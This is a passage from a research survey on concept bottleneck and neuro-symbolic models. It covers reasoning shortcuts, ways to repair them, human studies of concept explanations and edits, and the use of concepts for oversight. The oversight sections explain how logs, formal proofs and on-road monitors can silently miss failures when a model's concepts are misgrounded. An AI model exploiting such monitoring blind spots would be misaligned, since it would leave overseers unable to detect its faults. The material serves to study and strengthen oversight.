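| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Labels and entropy maximisation | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Labels, entropy maximisation and reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Pretraining on one image per digit, plus altered copies | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
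| Prototypes from one image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Labelling the 4s and 9s achieved little by itself, although in theory it should have been enough. The theory assumes that training fits both the sums and the concept labels perfectly, which it often doesn't in practice. Marconato and colleagues had found much the same in 2023. They also found that the concept labels interfered with the rest of the training for Logic Tensor Networks, so they gave those labels very little weight. A repaired model therefore still needs testing even when its shortcut count is zero.

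Prototypes were the only repair that worked for all three models. On the coloured shapes, they were barely better than pretraining on the same examples (0.94 against 0.91 for DeepProbLog), so most of the improvement there came from the labels.

Concepts were much harder to repair in real driving images. With 126 annotated BDD-OIA frames, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.08 to 0.16 (standard deviations 0.13 and 0.15) and reduced concept collapse from 0.82 to 0.35. The repaired model thus used more combinations of concepts but still got most concepts wrong.

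Marconato and colleagues had tried entropy maximisation on the same dataset in 2023, using all the training frames. Their scores aren't comparable with those for prototypes, because in their experiment DeepProbLog scored 0.39 on concepts before any repair.

| Training of DeepProbLog | F1 on actions | F1 on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Final labels only | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| With entropy maximisation | 0.721 | 0.481 |
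| With concept labels | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| With both | 0.683 | 0.617 |

Entropy maximisation improved the concepts without reducing label accuracy, but for some actions the model still predicted the same concepts regardless of the true reasons. The method also encourages the model to over-report rare concepts. If pedestrians appear in 5% of frames, it rewards the model for reporting them in closer to half.

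According to the 2026 overview, researchers have evaluated four strategies on BDD-OIA: concept labels, prototypes, entropy maximisation and abductive learning. None removed all the shortcuts. The overview lists six other strategies, including reconstruction and training on several tasks, that nobody has evaluated on this dataset.

### When the model also learns the rule

These repairs are less effective for a CBM, because it also learns its inference layer. In the driving task, annotating the three kinds of "stop" scene in the same order as before reduces the number of pairs of extractor and layer that fit the data from 216 to 54, then 10, then 1. After two steps, nine wrong pairs remain, compared with two wrong maps when people supply the rule.

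Even perfect concepts don't guarantee a good layer, as the earlier car that reported pedestrians correctly but stopped only for red lights showed.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the main repairs on CBMs that had to decide whether the sum of two digits was odd. All the models already processed the digits separately. For each kind of added training, the table gives the F1 score on final labels in the earlier experiment that left out pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one.

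| Added training | Kinds of pair in the training data | Missing kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True digits and answers for the layer | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Digit labels for the extractor | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Training the layer alone did not help because the extractor was still misreading the digits. Adding only digit labels left the layer with a rule that failed on the missing pairs. Doing both worked, but required a digit label for every training image.

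In a second experiment, the researchers gradually increased the share of images with concept labels and added other repairs. More concept labels improved both the concepts and the layer. Adding reconstruction, entropy maximisation, contrastive learning or all three did not improve either any further. Contrastive learning trains a model to assign the same concepts to altered copies of one image and different concepts to different images. It reduced concept collapse, so the models merged fewer digits but still gave them the wrong values. The results were similar on the Clevr scenes.

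BEARS helped somewhat in a version of DeepProbLog with a learned layer, raising the digit score from 0.07 to 0.30. However, the layer's score when given the true digits fell from 0.50 to 0.36.

If a developer knows the correct rule, the simplest way to avoid these extra failures is to write the rule down and stop training the layer. The repairs for a fixed rule then apply. If nobody can state the rule, as with many medical diagnoses, both parts need labels.

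### Removing an unwanted concept

Sometimes a concept means what its name says but shouldn't influence the label. A bird classifier might recognise beaches correctly but use them to identify waterbirds. Correcting "beach" on one photograph doesn't change the model's behaviour on the next. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) let users mark such concepts once for the whole model.

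Deleting the marked concepts may not be enough, because other concepts can carry the same information, or the model may have learned little else. Ordinary retraining on the same photographs can bring the problem back. In one bird model, users removed concepts such as "beach" and "forest", and retraining replaced them with "water" and "bamboo".

The paper's method, CBDebug, therefore changes the training data. It first records how strongly each unwanted concept scores on every training image. It then shuffles the class labels among the images to break any link between concept and class, and trains a small classifier to tell real pairs of scores and labels from shuffled ones. Each image receives the weight

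p / (1 − p),

where p is the probability that its pair came from the shuffled set.

Suppose that, of 100 photographs, 45 show waterbirds on water, 5 waterbirds on land, 45 land birds on land and 5 land birds on water. After shuffling, each of the four groups would contain 25 photographs on average. For a waterbird on land, p is 25 / (25 + 5) = 0.83, so its weight is 5. For a waterbird on water, p is 25 / (25 + 45) = 0.36, so its weight is 0.56. Each group then has a total weight of 25, so the background no longer helps predict the bird.

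CBDebug also adds pieces or blended images of unwanted concepts to some low-weight photographs without changing their class labels. For example, it adds bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water. Finally, it retrains the model on the altered and reweighted data.

Six people tested the method on two types of model. PIP-Net learns its concepts as image patches, while Post-hoc CBM uses CLIP to score concepts described in words. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on the group where it did worst, such as waterbirds on land. MetaShift is another image collection with a known misleading correlation.

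| Method | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, birds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Removal only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Removal alone made Post-hoc CBM worse, probably because it had only 10 to 30 concepts and depended heavily on the ones that users deleted. CBDebug had a better average than the other methods in every column, although its results for Post-hoc CBM on birds varied widely (standard deviation 16.2). When a language model chose the unwanted concepts for a set of celebrity faces, accuracy on the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

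CBDebug can't repair a misgrounded concept, because it relies on the concept's score to identify the images that contain it. In the faulty car, an engineer might remove "red light" because it so often gives a false reason for stopping. That would also remove the model's only information about pedestrians, and CBDebug would then treat every pedestrian as an example of the unwanted concept. Engineers should therefore check what a score responds to before deleting it.

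### Choosing a repair

The right choice depends mostly on the fault and on how many labels the developers can afford.

| Fault | With few new labels | With a larger budget | Until the repair works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two concepts are cleanly swapped | Exchange their names and reconnect them in every rule | Same repair, tested on more images | Hide both |
| One score stands for several concepts | Add a rule or a second task, or use prototypes | Label scenes that separate the concepts, starting with the most dangerous | Show a joint name such as "reason to stop", without edits |
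| The concepts are accurate but the learned layer is wrong | Write the rule down, if anyone knows it | Train the layer on true concepts, including rare combinations | Show the concepts, without edits |
| An accurate concept shouldn't affect the label | Remove it, reweight the data and retrain | Collect images that break the misleading correlation | Keep showing it |
| A score leaks information about the label | Use hard scores or move the information to a side channel | Complete the list of concepts | Show yes or no, without edits |

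An accurate but unwanted concept should stay visible because it shows users the real reason for the model's prediction. If a bird guide identified a bird as a gull because it was on a beach, someone who saw "beach" listed as the reason would know to be suspicious.

When labels are scarce, prototypes are worth trying first on tasks with simple, distinct objects. For street scenes, the evidence for prototypes is too weak to rely on them, and the money is better spent labelling one or two dangerous concepts thoroughly than spread across all 21. Developers can combine repairs, but some of them conflict. For example, smoothing keeps concept scores away from 0 and 1, while concept labels push them towards those values.

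A repair has to be more reliable when mistakes could do more harm. In a bird guide, showing a doubtful concept with a warning may be enough. In a car or a hospital, developers should hide a concept if believing it could lead someone to do something dangerous, unless tests on new images have shown that the repair worked. Hiding the concept doesn't make the model safer, because its score still affects the label. Users also lose a chance to notice the fault, so engineers should keep recording the score.

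Developers must decide separately whether to let people edit a concept, because one that is accurate enough to show can still be unsafe to edit. For example, an edit may give the layer a combination of concepts it has never received, and the layer may respond badly. If a true correction can turn "stop" into "go" while a pedestrian is in the road, developers should disable that correction even if corrections help on average. Under the fixed driving rule, developers could still let passengers add reasons to stop but not delete them. With a learned layer, even an added reason to stop can make the car go, so passengers need a brake that works independently of the concepts.

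## What people do with concept explanations

How people use a concept also affects whether it is safe to show or edit. Studies with human participants measure trust in several ways. Agreement is how often a person's answer matches the model's, and stated trust is what people report in a questionnaire. Trust is warranted to the extent that people accept the model's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

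High agreement with a model doesn't mean that trust in it is warranted. Suppose a model labels 10 skin images as cancer or not cancer and gets 7 right, and two doctors each agree with it on 7 images.

| | Model's right labels accepted | Model's wrong labels accepted | Agreement | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 70% | 100% |
| Doctor B | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 70% | 40% |

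People can also be right to trust a model's label even when they shouldn't trust its explanation. For example, the faulty car that reports a pedestrian as a red light is still correct to stop. Most studies measure only whether people accept the label.

### Skin images and blackjack

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues report two studies of people working with CBMs. In one, 12 dermatology specialists and trainees each judged whether 10 photographs showed malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". It got 91% of concepts and 88% of labels right on its test set, but only 70% of labels on the study's images. All participants could change concepts with sliders and watch the label update, and half also saw saliency maps.

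Seven of the 12 participants made 93 edits, 14 of which changed the model's label. Participants agreed with the model's original label on 82% of the images they didn't edit and 66% of those they did. Furby and colleagues suggest that editing helped people match their trust to the model's 70% accuracy. But people are probably more likely to edit when they already disagree with the label, and the example of Doctor B shows that someone's agreement rate can match the model's accuracy even when their judgement is poor.

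The participants' own accuracy was 78%, with almost no difference between those who made edits and those who didn't. Since the task had two possible answers, the overall figures imply that participants agreed with about 90% of the model's correct labels and about half of its wrong ones. They may have made some of the same mistakes without the model, but the study had no unaided group for comparison.

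In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack each. From the second game on, either an accurate or a degraded model read the cards and suggested moves. The accurate model got 99.8% of concepts and 98.9% of labels right on test images. The researchers trained the degraded model on aces and sevens with an unusual design, so it sometimes misread standard cards. It got 96.4% of concepts and 81.3% of labels right.

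Each model had four groups of 13 players, and the groups saw different amounts of information. Of the 52 players who could edit concepts, 23 did. They made 243 edits, 29 of which changed the label. The table gives the percentage of moves on which players chose the best option.

| What players saw | Accurate model | Degraded model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Move and concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
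| Move and editable concepts: players who made no edits | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Move and editable concepts: players who made edits | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| The same with saliency maps: players who made no edits | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| The same with saliency maps: players who made edits | 83.4 | 86.6 |

Showing concepts raised agreement and accuracy, although both results only just reached statistical significance. Making edits didn't significantly raise accuracy. The apparent benefit with the degraded model comes from small groups of people who chose whether to edit.

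Players agreed with the model on 87% of moves where they edited the concepts and 77% of moves where they didn't. However, the 87% counts a match with any suggestion the model gave during editing, so players who edited had several chances to agree. On the 60 moves with edits, players matched the model's original suggestion 46 times and its final one 50 times. Some players may have adjusted the concepts until the model suggested the move they already wanted.

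Furby and colleagues conclude that editing can lead to over-trust, because it increased players' agreement with the accurate model without improving their accuracy. But players agreed with that model on only 80% of moves. If the model was as accurate in the games as on test images, following every suggestion would have made players about 99% accurate, so most of them trusted it too little.

People's edits usually made the concepts more accurate, but they improved the labels of only the degraded model. The researchers suspect this is because people and models use concepts differently. Another possible reason is that many edits weren't meant as corrections. By the paper's definition, 45 of the specialists' 93 edits and 160 of the players' 243 were explorations, such as moving a slider to an intermediate value or changing the same concept repeatedly. The skin model may also have contributed,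 since Shin and colleagues found that even true concept values could increase label errors on that dataset.

Questionnaires didn't distinguish well between the groups either. Players who saw only the accurate model's suggested moves rated its explanations at 0.74 out of 1, the same as players who could see and edit its concepts.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran much larger studies, with 363 people judging whether emails were fraudulent and 342 telling two species of sparrow apart. The researchers randomly assigned most participants to one of four kinds of support. Each person judged 10 items, and the model was right on eight of them. It used only six concepts, which people could switch on or off in the editable version.

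| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support significantly improved accuracy. On sparrows, only the two that included concepts did, and neither was significantly better than the label alone. The clearest sign of better-warranted trust came from emails the model mislabeled. People who saw only the label accepted 45% of the wrong labels, while people who also saw fixed concepts accepted 32%.

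Being able to edit made no significant difference overall, but about a third of the people who could edit never did. Excluding them raises the editing group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. This comparison is weaker because the people who chose to edit may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the whole gain, because excluding people who never edited made no difference on emails.

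People were better at finding wrong concepts for sparrows than for emails. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones for sparrows, compared with 22% and 9% for emails. Even so, they could have introduced more errors than they fixed. If 10% of 600 sparrow concepts were wrong, people would at these rates fix 20 of the 60 wrong ones and change 27 of the 540 right ones. Fixes outnumber new errors only if more than about 13% of sparrow concepts or 29% of email concepts are wrong. Some of the changes were probably experiments that people later undid.

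Average stated trust didn't differ significantly between the groups with AI support. But in both studies, people who had made edits were less likely than those in the label-only group to say the system could outperform a novice. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) describes a similar effect in its title. Lower stated trust may be appropriate if editing reveals real faults.

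### How many concepts people can check

Six concepts are far fewer than the 112 in the standard bird task. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in photographs of scenes and then guess which of four labels a model had given each one. Some participants saw example images instead of concepts.

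| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts that people recognised | Model's label predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

People took more time with longer lists and missed more of the concepts on them. When asked to weigh simplicity against how many of the model's predictions an explanation could account for, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32. That limit is high for someone who has to correct the concepts, because people missed more than a quarter of those present even with a list of eight.

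The format of an explanation also matters. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), people who compared explanations for bird identification tended to prefer ones that drew boxes around parts of the bird in their photograph. A plain list of concepts doesn't show where the model found them. A box labeled "red light" around a pedestrian would make the car's mistake much easier to notice, as long as the box showed what the score depended on.

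### When the explanation is wrong

A false reason doesn't necessarily make people doubt a correct decision. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which most participants tried to reconcile a flawed explanation with the AI's correct decision. Similarly, a passenger told that her car stopped for a red light might assume there is one she hasn't seen. Participants were more likely to question the decision when the visual and written explanations conflicted.

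Bogani and colleagues found tentative evidence of the opposite reaction. When the model had labelled a sparrow image correctly, each additional wrong concept on display reduced the odds of accepting the label by an estimated 28% among people who couldn't edit, but had little effect among people who could. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the 28% reduction on its own was not. No image had more than two wrong concepts, and the researchers hadn't varied the errors deliberately.

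In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how accurate the explanations were. They showed 200 people graphs with highlights that supposedly marked the part an AI had used to classify each graph. Each group saw highlights that overlapped with the true part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds, participants predicted the AI's decisions. They did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

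Some participants predicted the decisions well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their performance only when the highlights were fully correct. If the same holds for concept explanations, asking users whether they understand a model will be least informative when its explanations are false. It may not hold, because anyone can check a claim about a red light, while highlights on a graph have no everyday meaning.

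According to Baer and colleagues, incorrect explanations made people less accurate in earlier experiments by Morrison and colleagues on identifying birds and by Spitzer and colleagues on identifying architectural styles. Spitzer's participants also performed worse when they later did the task without the AI. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) found that highlighting where the AI had detected a fault gave no overall benefit. Some highlights were misplaced, and the effect of highlighting depended on whether the AI was correct.

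Explanations can also make people accept wrong answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), with more than 1,500 participants, found that explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce reliance on wrong answers.

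*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measures reliance by asking people for their answer before and after they see the AI's suggestion. It counts switching from a wrong answer to a right suggestion as warranted trust, switching from a right answer to a wrong suggestion as overtrust, and keeping a wrong answer despite a right suggestion as undertrust. With text explanations, people without AI experience gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion 73% of the time. Asking for both answers would have resolved much of the ambiguity in the blackjack study, because it distinguishes people the AI persuaded from people who already agreed with it.

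One promising remedy is to give reasons against an answer as well as for it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who couldn't solve a problem themselves performed about as well with two-sided explanations as with a summary of the model's reasoning, but they accepted fewer wrong answers. A concept-based model could also show the concepts that count against its label. But if those concepts were wrongly grounded, the reasons against the label would be unreliable too.

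### Doubt and mistakes in corrections

Users can be unsure about a concept or get it wrong. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to describe two bird photographs each. For each of 28 features, such as bill shape or tail shape, participants selected the plausible options and gave each a probability. Most were reasonably well calibrated, partly because they correctly gave zero to rare options, but a few were very poorly calibrated. On average, participants set high probabilities too high and low ones too low.

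The researchers then entered these answers into trained models. Some answers corrected a wrong label, and others made a right label wrong. In related tests, models trained only on yes-or-no values with no uncertainty performed poorly when given uncertain corrections. Training on uncertain values helped, but too much uncertainty in training could be harmful.

Recording how sure a person is doesn't solve the problem by itself. Annotators of the original bird dataset could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues found that results could change dramatically depending on which probability they substituted for "probably". How they divided the remaining probability among the other answers also mattered. Someone who thinks a bill is probably dagger-shaped may consider a pointed bill possible but be certain that it isn't rounded.

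These findings make it hard to choose an interface. Collins and colleagues want people to be able to express doubt, especially when part of the bird is out of view. Bogani and colleagues allowed only on and off. They criticise the sliders in the blackjack study because intermediate values make little sense for facts such as whether the dealer's card is worth 10. A "can't tell" button that leaves the predicted score unchanged would spare users from having to guess or invent a probability.

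Another approach is to ask people only when they are likely to know better than the model. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) adds a "defer" option to every concept and to the final label. The model is trained to minimise the number of mistakes plus a penalty λ for each question put to a person. Suppose the model has a 15% chance of getting a concept wrong, the person has a 5% chance, and λ is 0.05. The expected loss is 0.15 if the model answers and 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 if it defers, so it should defer. If the person is also wrong 15% of the time, the expected loss from deferring rises to 0.20, so the model should answer.

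On everyday images with an incomplete list of concepts, a model that could defer to a person without penalty reached 98.4% accuracy while still choosing 82% of the labels itself. Accuracy fell to 82.9% when the penalty for deferring was high. On the bird task, the researchers simulated fallible people by drawing their concept answers from the annotators' recorded uncertainty. Letting the model defer concepts as well as the species was no better than letting it defer only the species, which the simulated person always identified correctly.

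Pugnana and colleagues didn't test their models with people in live use. Training the models also requires concept labels and examples of human answers. Because the objective counts mistakes in each concept separately, it doesn't account for cases where correctly fixing one concept makes the label prediction worse because other concepts are still wrong.

### An experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have shown people a model that the researchers knew had misgrounded or leaking concepts. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) suggested testing bad explanations for correct answers, but it studied language models. The degraded blackjack model's ordinary mistakes also led to wrong suggestions, which gave players a reason to be suspicious. The email model came closer, because it got 92% of labels right but detected only 7% of the emails meant to make the reader open an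 attachment. However, Bogani and colleagues didn't examine how participants responded to that concept.

The existing studies therefore suggest that a short list of mostly accurate concepts can sometimes help people judge a model's answers, but we can't tell from them whether people would notice a reasoning shortcut or leakage.

A driving simulator could safely provide the missing evidence. Researchers would build two models that give identical, correct labels in every test scene. One would have accurate concepts, and the other would report pedestrians as red lights. Researchers would randomly assign each participant one of the models and one of three displays: the label alone, the label with concepts, or the label with editable concepts. Some scenes would show a pedestrian crossing while the traffic light is green.

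Participants would first decide whether the car should go, then see the model's output and decide again. They would also say whether they believed the explanation and predict what an ambulance with the same extractor would do in an emergency. Because both models give the same labels before any edits, people should trust those labels equally, but they should put much less trust in the faulty model's explanations and in an ambulance that uses its extractor. The researchers would record which concept people edited first and whether they accepted "go" after a true correction. A final questionnaire would show whether people's stated trust matched their earlier answers and actions.

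Testing leakage would require a third model with accurate but leaky concepts, and an interface that lets people confirm a concept as well as change it. In the email and sparrow studies, people could only switch a concept to its opposite or restore its original score, so they couldn't have erased leaked information by confirming a correct concept.

The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If 20% of people with the accurate model and 40% of people with the faulty one made a dangerous final decision in a particular scene, about 80 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting rarer mistakes would require more participants, and the researchers would have to repeat the study with trained drivers or safety inspectors before applying the results to them.

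## Using concept inspection for oversight

An overseer, such as a safety inspector or a hospital's quality manager, is responsible for thousands of decisions but sees few of them as they happen. Concepts could help her review the recorded reasons for past decisions, prove or monitor compliance with rules about what the system may do, and override a decision by editing one of its reasons. The concepts must meet different requirements for each use.

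### Reviewing the record

A reviewer needs the recorded concepts to match what was in the images and to account for the labels. Suppose an inspector audits the faulty car, whose "red light" output also switches on for pedestrians. For the 100 street images, its log shows 60 stops, all for red lights. The car actually stopped 40 times for red lights and 20 times for pedestrians. If someone complains about how the car treats pedestrians, the inspector will find no record of them in the log.

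A whole log can reveal a fault that a single explanation can't. If one street scene in five normally contains a pedestrian, the chance of finding none in 100 unrelated scenes is about 2 in 10 billion. An inspector who compared a log showing no pedestrians with a traffic count would therefore know something was wrong. But an extractor that swapped red lights and pedestrians would log 20 red lights and 40 pedestrians, which would look normal for a busy street. To catch the swap, the inspector also needs some of the images, including ones with no reported concepts, and people to label them.

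The log should also keep the exact scores. For the leaky bird model, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 would at least show that the model was using more than wing colour, which yes-or-no values would hide.

### An empty proof

Suppose engineers want to prove that an ambulance with the faulty extractor stops for pedestrians, even in an emergency. They write the requirement as

pedestrian output = 1 → stop

and check it against the emergency rule, which gives "stop" exactly when the pedestrian output is 1. The table shows how often each pair of outputs occurs in the 100 street images.

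| Red light output | Pedestrian output | Action in an emergency | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | go | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | go | 60 |
| 0 | 1 | stop | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | stop | 0 |

The requirement concerns only the last two rows, and the ambulance stops in both, so the proof is valid. But the extractor never produces either pair, and in 20 of the 60 images in the second row, the ambulance drives at a pedestrian. Logicians call this proof vacuous, because an "if–then" statement is true when the "if" part never happens. If the engineers verified the whole model, from pixels to label, they could also prove "if the pedestrian output is 1, go".

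Monitoring the ambulance on the road has the same weakness. An alarm that sounds whenever the pedestrian output is 1 and the ambulance keeps moving would not sound in any of the 20 failures.

Engineers can detect an empty proof by counting how often its condition holds in scenes with pedestrians, which here is 0 times out of 20. A high count isn't enough, though, because the condition also holds often when an extractor swaps the two concepts. Such an extractor activates "pedestrian" at every red light without a pedestrian, so the ambulance stops for those lights but drives at pedestrians who cross on green. The engineers still have to check the concept's meaning on labelled images to find out what the proof covers.

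### Taking the meaning from a second network

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to prove rules such as "the car slows down whenever a stop sign is in view". Because nobody can define a stop sign as a formula over pixels, the researchers train a second network to recognise stop signs. They then try to prove that whenever this network detects a stop sign, the driving network outputs "decelerate". A program translates the networks and the rule into a logical formula, and a solver searches for an image that breaks the rule. If no such image exists, the rule holds for every input. If one does, the solver can return it as a counterexample. The researchers tested a prototype on networks for German traffic signs and handwritten digits.

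With a good pedestrian detector as the second network, the ambulance would rightly fail this test, because the solver could find an image in which the detector reports a pedestrian and the ambulance still goes. But the guarantee depends on the detector's accuracy, so if the detector misses 2% of pedestrians, the proof doesn't cover them.

Xie and colleagues consider adequate detectors essential. They recommend training a detector on different data from the network it checks, and preferably giving it a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic errors. For example, the annotations in BDD-OIA often leave out pedestrians who cross at a red light, so a detector and an ambulance's network that were both trained on these annotations could both miss those people. The proof could then succeed even if the ambulance drives at them. Xie and colleagues also suggest that regulators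 or testing bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could supply reference detectors.

Marconato and colleagues' warning about proofs that rely on named concepts applies most directly when engineers state a rule in the model's own concepts. If they instead use a separate detector trained on accurate pedestrian labels, a reasoning shortcut in the driving model can't make the proof meaningless.

### Overriding a decision

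Verghese and colleagues present concept edits as a means of human oversight, provided that the edits have predictable and beneficial effects. Editing concepts requires more of a model than reviewing them does. The score must track its concept, the label must depend on the score, and the inference layer must respond well even when the overseer corrects only some of the concepts, because partial corrections can increase the error.

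Editing a concept is useful mainly when an overseer knows a relevant fact but not the right decision. A radiologist, for example, may see a bone spur but be unsure of the arthritis grade. An overseer who already knows the right decision doesn't need to inspect or edit concepts, because she can override the model's decision directly. A driver can brake, for instance, regardless of what the model's "pedestrian" output means.

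### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, detect malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

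These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), a new regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, but didn't change the duties themselves. Those uses include the triage of emergency patients. For other high-risk systems, such as AI built into regulated products, the duties apply from August 2028. Road vehicles mostly come under separate safety laws, so the car and the ambulance only illustrate the duties here.

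Developers might offer concepts as a way to comply with Article 14, though it doesn't require them. A concept record could help people interpret outputs if tests have shown that the concepts are accurate. Monitoring rules could help people detect malfunctions if the rules don't depend entirely on the model's own concepts. The over-reliance duty is harder to meet with concepts, because a plausible but false explanation can create misplaced trust. Article 14 also covers the power to override outputs, and editing concepts is a poor way to provide it because an edit may not change the output as intended.

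### Right answers from wrong symbols

Language models can replace the trained extractor in a neuro-symbolic system. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on tasks where a program computes the answer from "symbols", their word for concepts. They trained extractors on final answers using Scallop, a neuro-symbolic framework, and prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash to read the symbols without further training.

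Stein and colleagues then selected the problems that the trained model got right and the prompted one got wrong, and checked the trained model's symbols. The symbols were correct in none of the selected problems about family relationships in short texts, 14% of those about pictures of simple objects, and 16% of those about identifying plants from their leaves, where people judged the symbols. They call this symbol hallucination.

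In one of the family problems, the trained model invented the fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son, which led to the right answer. Gemini extracted the correct facts, but the program's rules were too limited to derive the answer from them. In a reasoning shortcut, the rules are correct but allow a wrong reading. Symbol hallucination is a broader term that also covers cases where the rules are flawed, which can make a wrong reading the only way to reach the right answer.

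Marconato and colleagues describe symbol hallucination as a failure of prompted language models, but in the experiment it appeared in trained extractors. Stein and colleagues argue that prompting avoids it, which is plausible because nobody adjusts a prompted model's symbols to make the program's answers correct. However, they report no check of the symbols behind Gemini's correct answers, so a prompted model might also reach correct answers from wrong symbols. Their percentages describe only the selected problems, not everything the trained model got right.

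The best prompted system was 39 percentage points more accurate than the best trained one on family relationships but 31 points less accurate on leaves. Still, correct symbols with a wrong answer are easier for an overseer to deal with than wrong symbols with a correct answer. She has a reason to investigate because the answer is wrong, and she can look for the error in the program because the symbols are correct.

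Researchers don't yet know whether language models learn reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. The existing theory assumes an extractor and a separate inference layer, and Marconato and colleagues expect that it would need extending. They point to a possible link with work by Jiang and Bansal (2019) on questions that require two facts. A model asked which city in the Orange Free State was the birthplace of the author of *The Lord of the Rings* can answer "Bloemfontein" just because the question mentions the Orange Free State, without identifying Tolkien. This resembles a joint reasoning shortcut in which the concepts are right and the learned rule is wrong, but nobody has worked out the connection.

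### Language models with concept layers

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs that splits its internal state into three parts before it chooses a token: a weighted sum of more than 33,000 named concepts, a weighted sum of a much larger set of unnamed ones, and a remainder. The final step is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts, and an overseer can read how much each named concept contributed to it.

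That calculation is exact, but it doesn't guarantee that the concepts match their names. The concepts are supervised with labels that software assigned to more than a trillion tokens of training text, so leakage is a more obvious risk than a reasoning shortcut. To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced the predicted named concepts with the software's labels throughout the earliest training and less often later. The unnamed concepts and the remainder still act as side channels.

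Steerling-8B's reported "concept contribution" is 0.876 out of 1, but this measure includes unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contributed 1 unit to a token's score, the unnamed ones 7 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 8/9, or 0.89, even though the named concepts supplied only a ninth of the total. In another test, a language model rated how well the words each concept promotes match its name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. These ratings don't show whether a concept is active in the right passages.

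Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether editing these concepts could correct medical mistakes. They gave Steerling-8B 200 patient cases written by a physician, 132 of which described a hazard needing action. The model detected 47 of these hazards and missed 85. For each case, the researchers edited the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard and, as a control, edited random concepts.

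| Edit | Missed hazards fixed | Detected hazards lost | Detected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 39 of 132 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high value from detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | 42 of 132 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | 44 of 132 |

Every edit in the table did more harm than good, and the difference between editing hazard concepts and editing random ones was not statistically significant. Basu and colleagues conclude that the edits disturbed the model generally instead of correcting its reasoning.

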